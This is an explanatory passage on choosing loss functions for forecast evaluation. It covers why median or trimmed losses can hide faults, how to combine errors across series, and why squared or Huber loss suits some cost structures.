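The forecast that minimizes the median absolute error is the midpoint of the shortest interval containing half of the outcomes, not the median outcome. Here that interval runs from 0 to 0.69, so a forecast of 0.35 would score better than the true mean or the true median. Using the median squared error would give the same result, because squaring the absolute errors does not change their order.

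Trimming also removes different days for different forecasters. If a software fault makes one forecaster predict 1,000 instead of 10 on one day in ten, dropping that forecaster's largest tenth of losses hides the fault completely. Using the median loss would hide even more faults of this kind.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) discusses the same trade-off when analysts combine errors from many series. Medians and geometric means are less sensitive to outlying series, whereas an arithmetic mean reveals that such series exist. A geometric mean has the further drawback of becoming zero if any single error is zero. The paper also criticizes replacing extreme errors with a fixed limit, because the result estimates neither a mean nor a median. It cites advice to apply several summaries to the same errors, since disagreement between them can reveal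 a problem. A median loss is useful as one of these summaries because it describes a typical day or series, while a consistent score decides the ranking.

### When large errors should dominate

A single day with a large forecast error can cost more than months of small errors. Suppose a power company has to cover any shortfall at short notice, and the first megawatt costs 1 and each further megawatt costs 1 more than the one before. A shortfall of 10 megawatts then costs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, and a shortfall of 100 costs 5,050, about 92 times as much. If surpluses are equally expensive, squared loss closely approximates the company's costs, and a loss that limits the influence of the large error would select forecasts that cost more.

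Quantile scores suit bets with fixed stakes, and scores for the mean suit investments with unlimited profits and losses. Taggart shows that Huber loss suits cases in between, such as when an investor gives up profits beyond a certain size in exchange for protection against losses beyond a certain size.

A ranking of forecasts that depends on one costly day is still uncertain, and the remedy is to collect more data or report the uncertainty. Changing the loss would make the ranking more stable, but it would also judge the forecasts by a different criterion.
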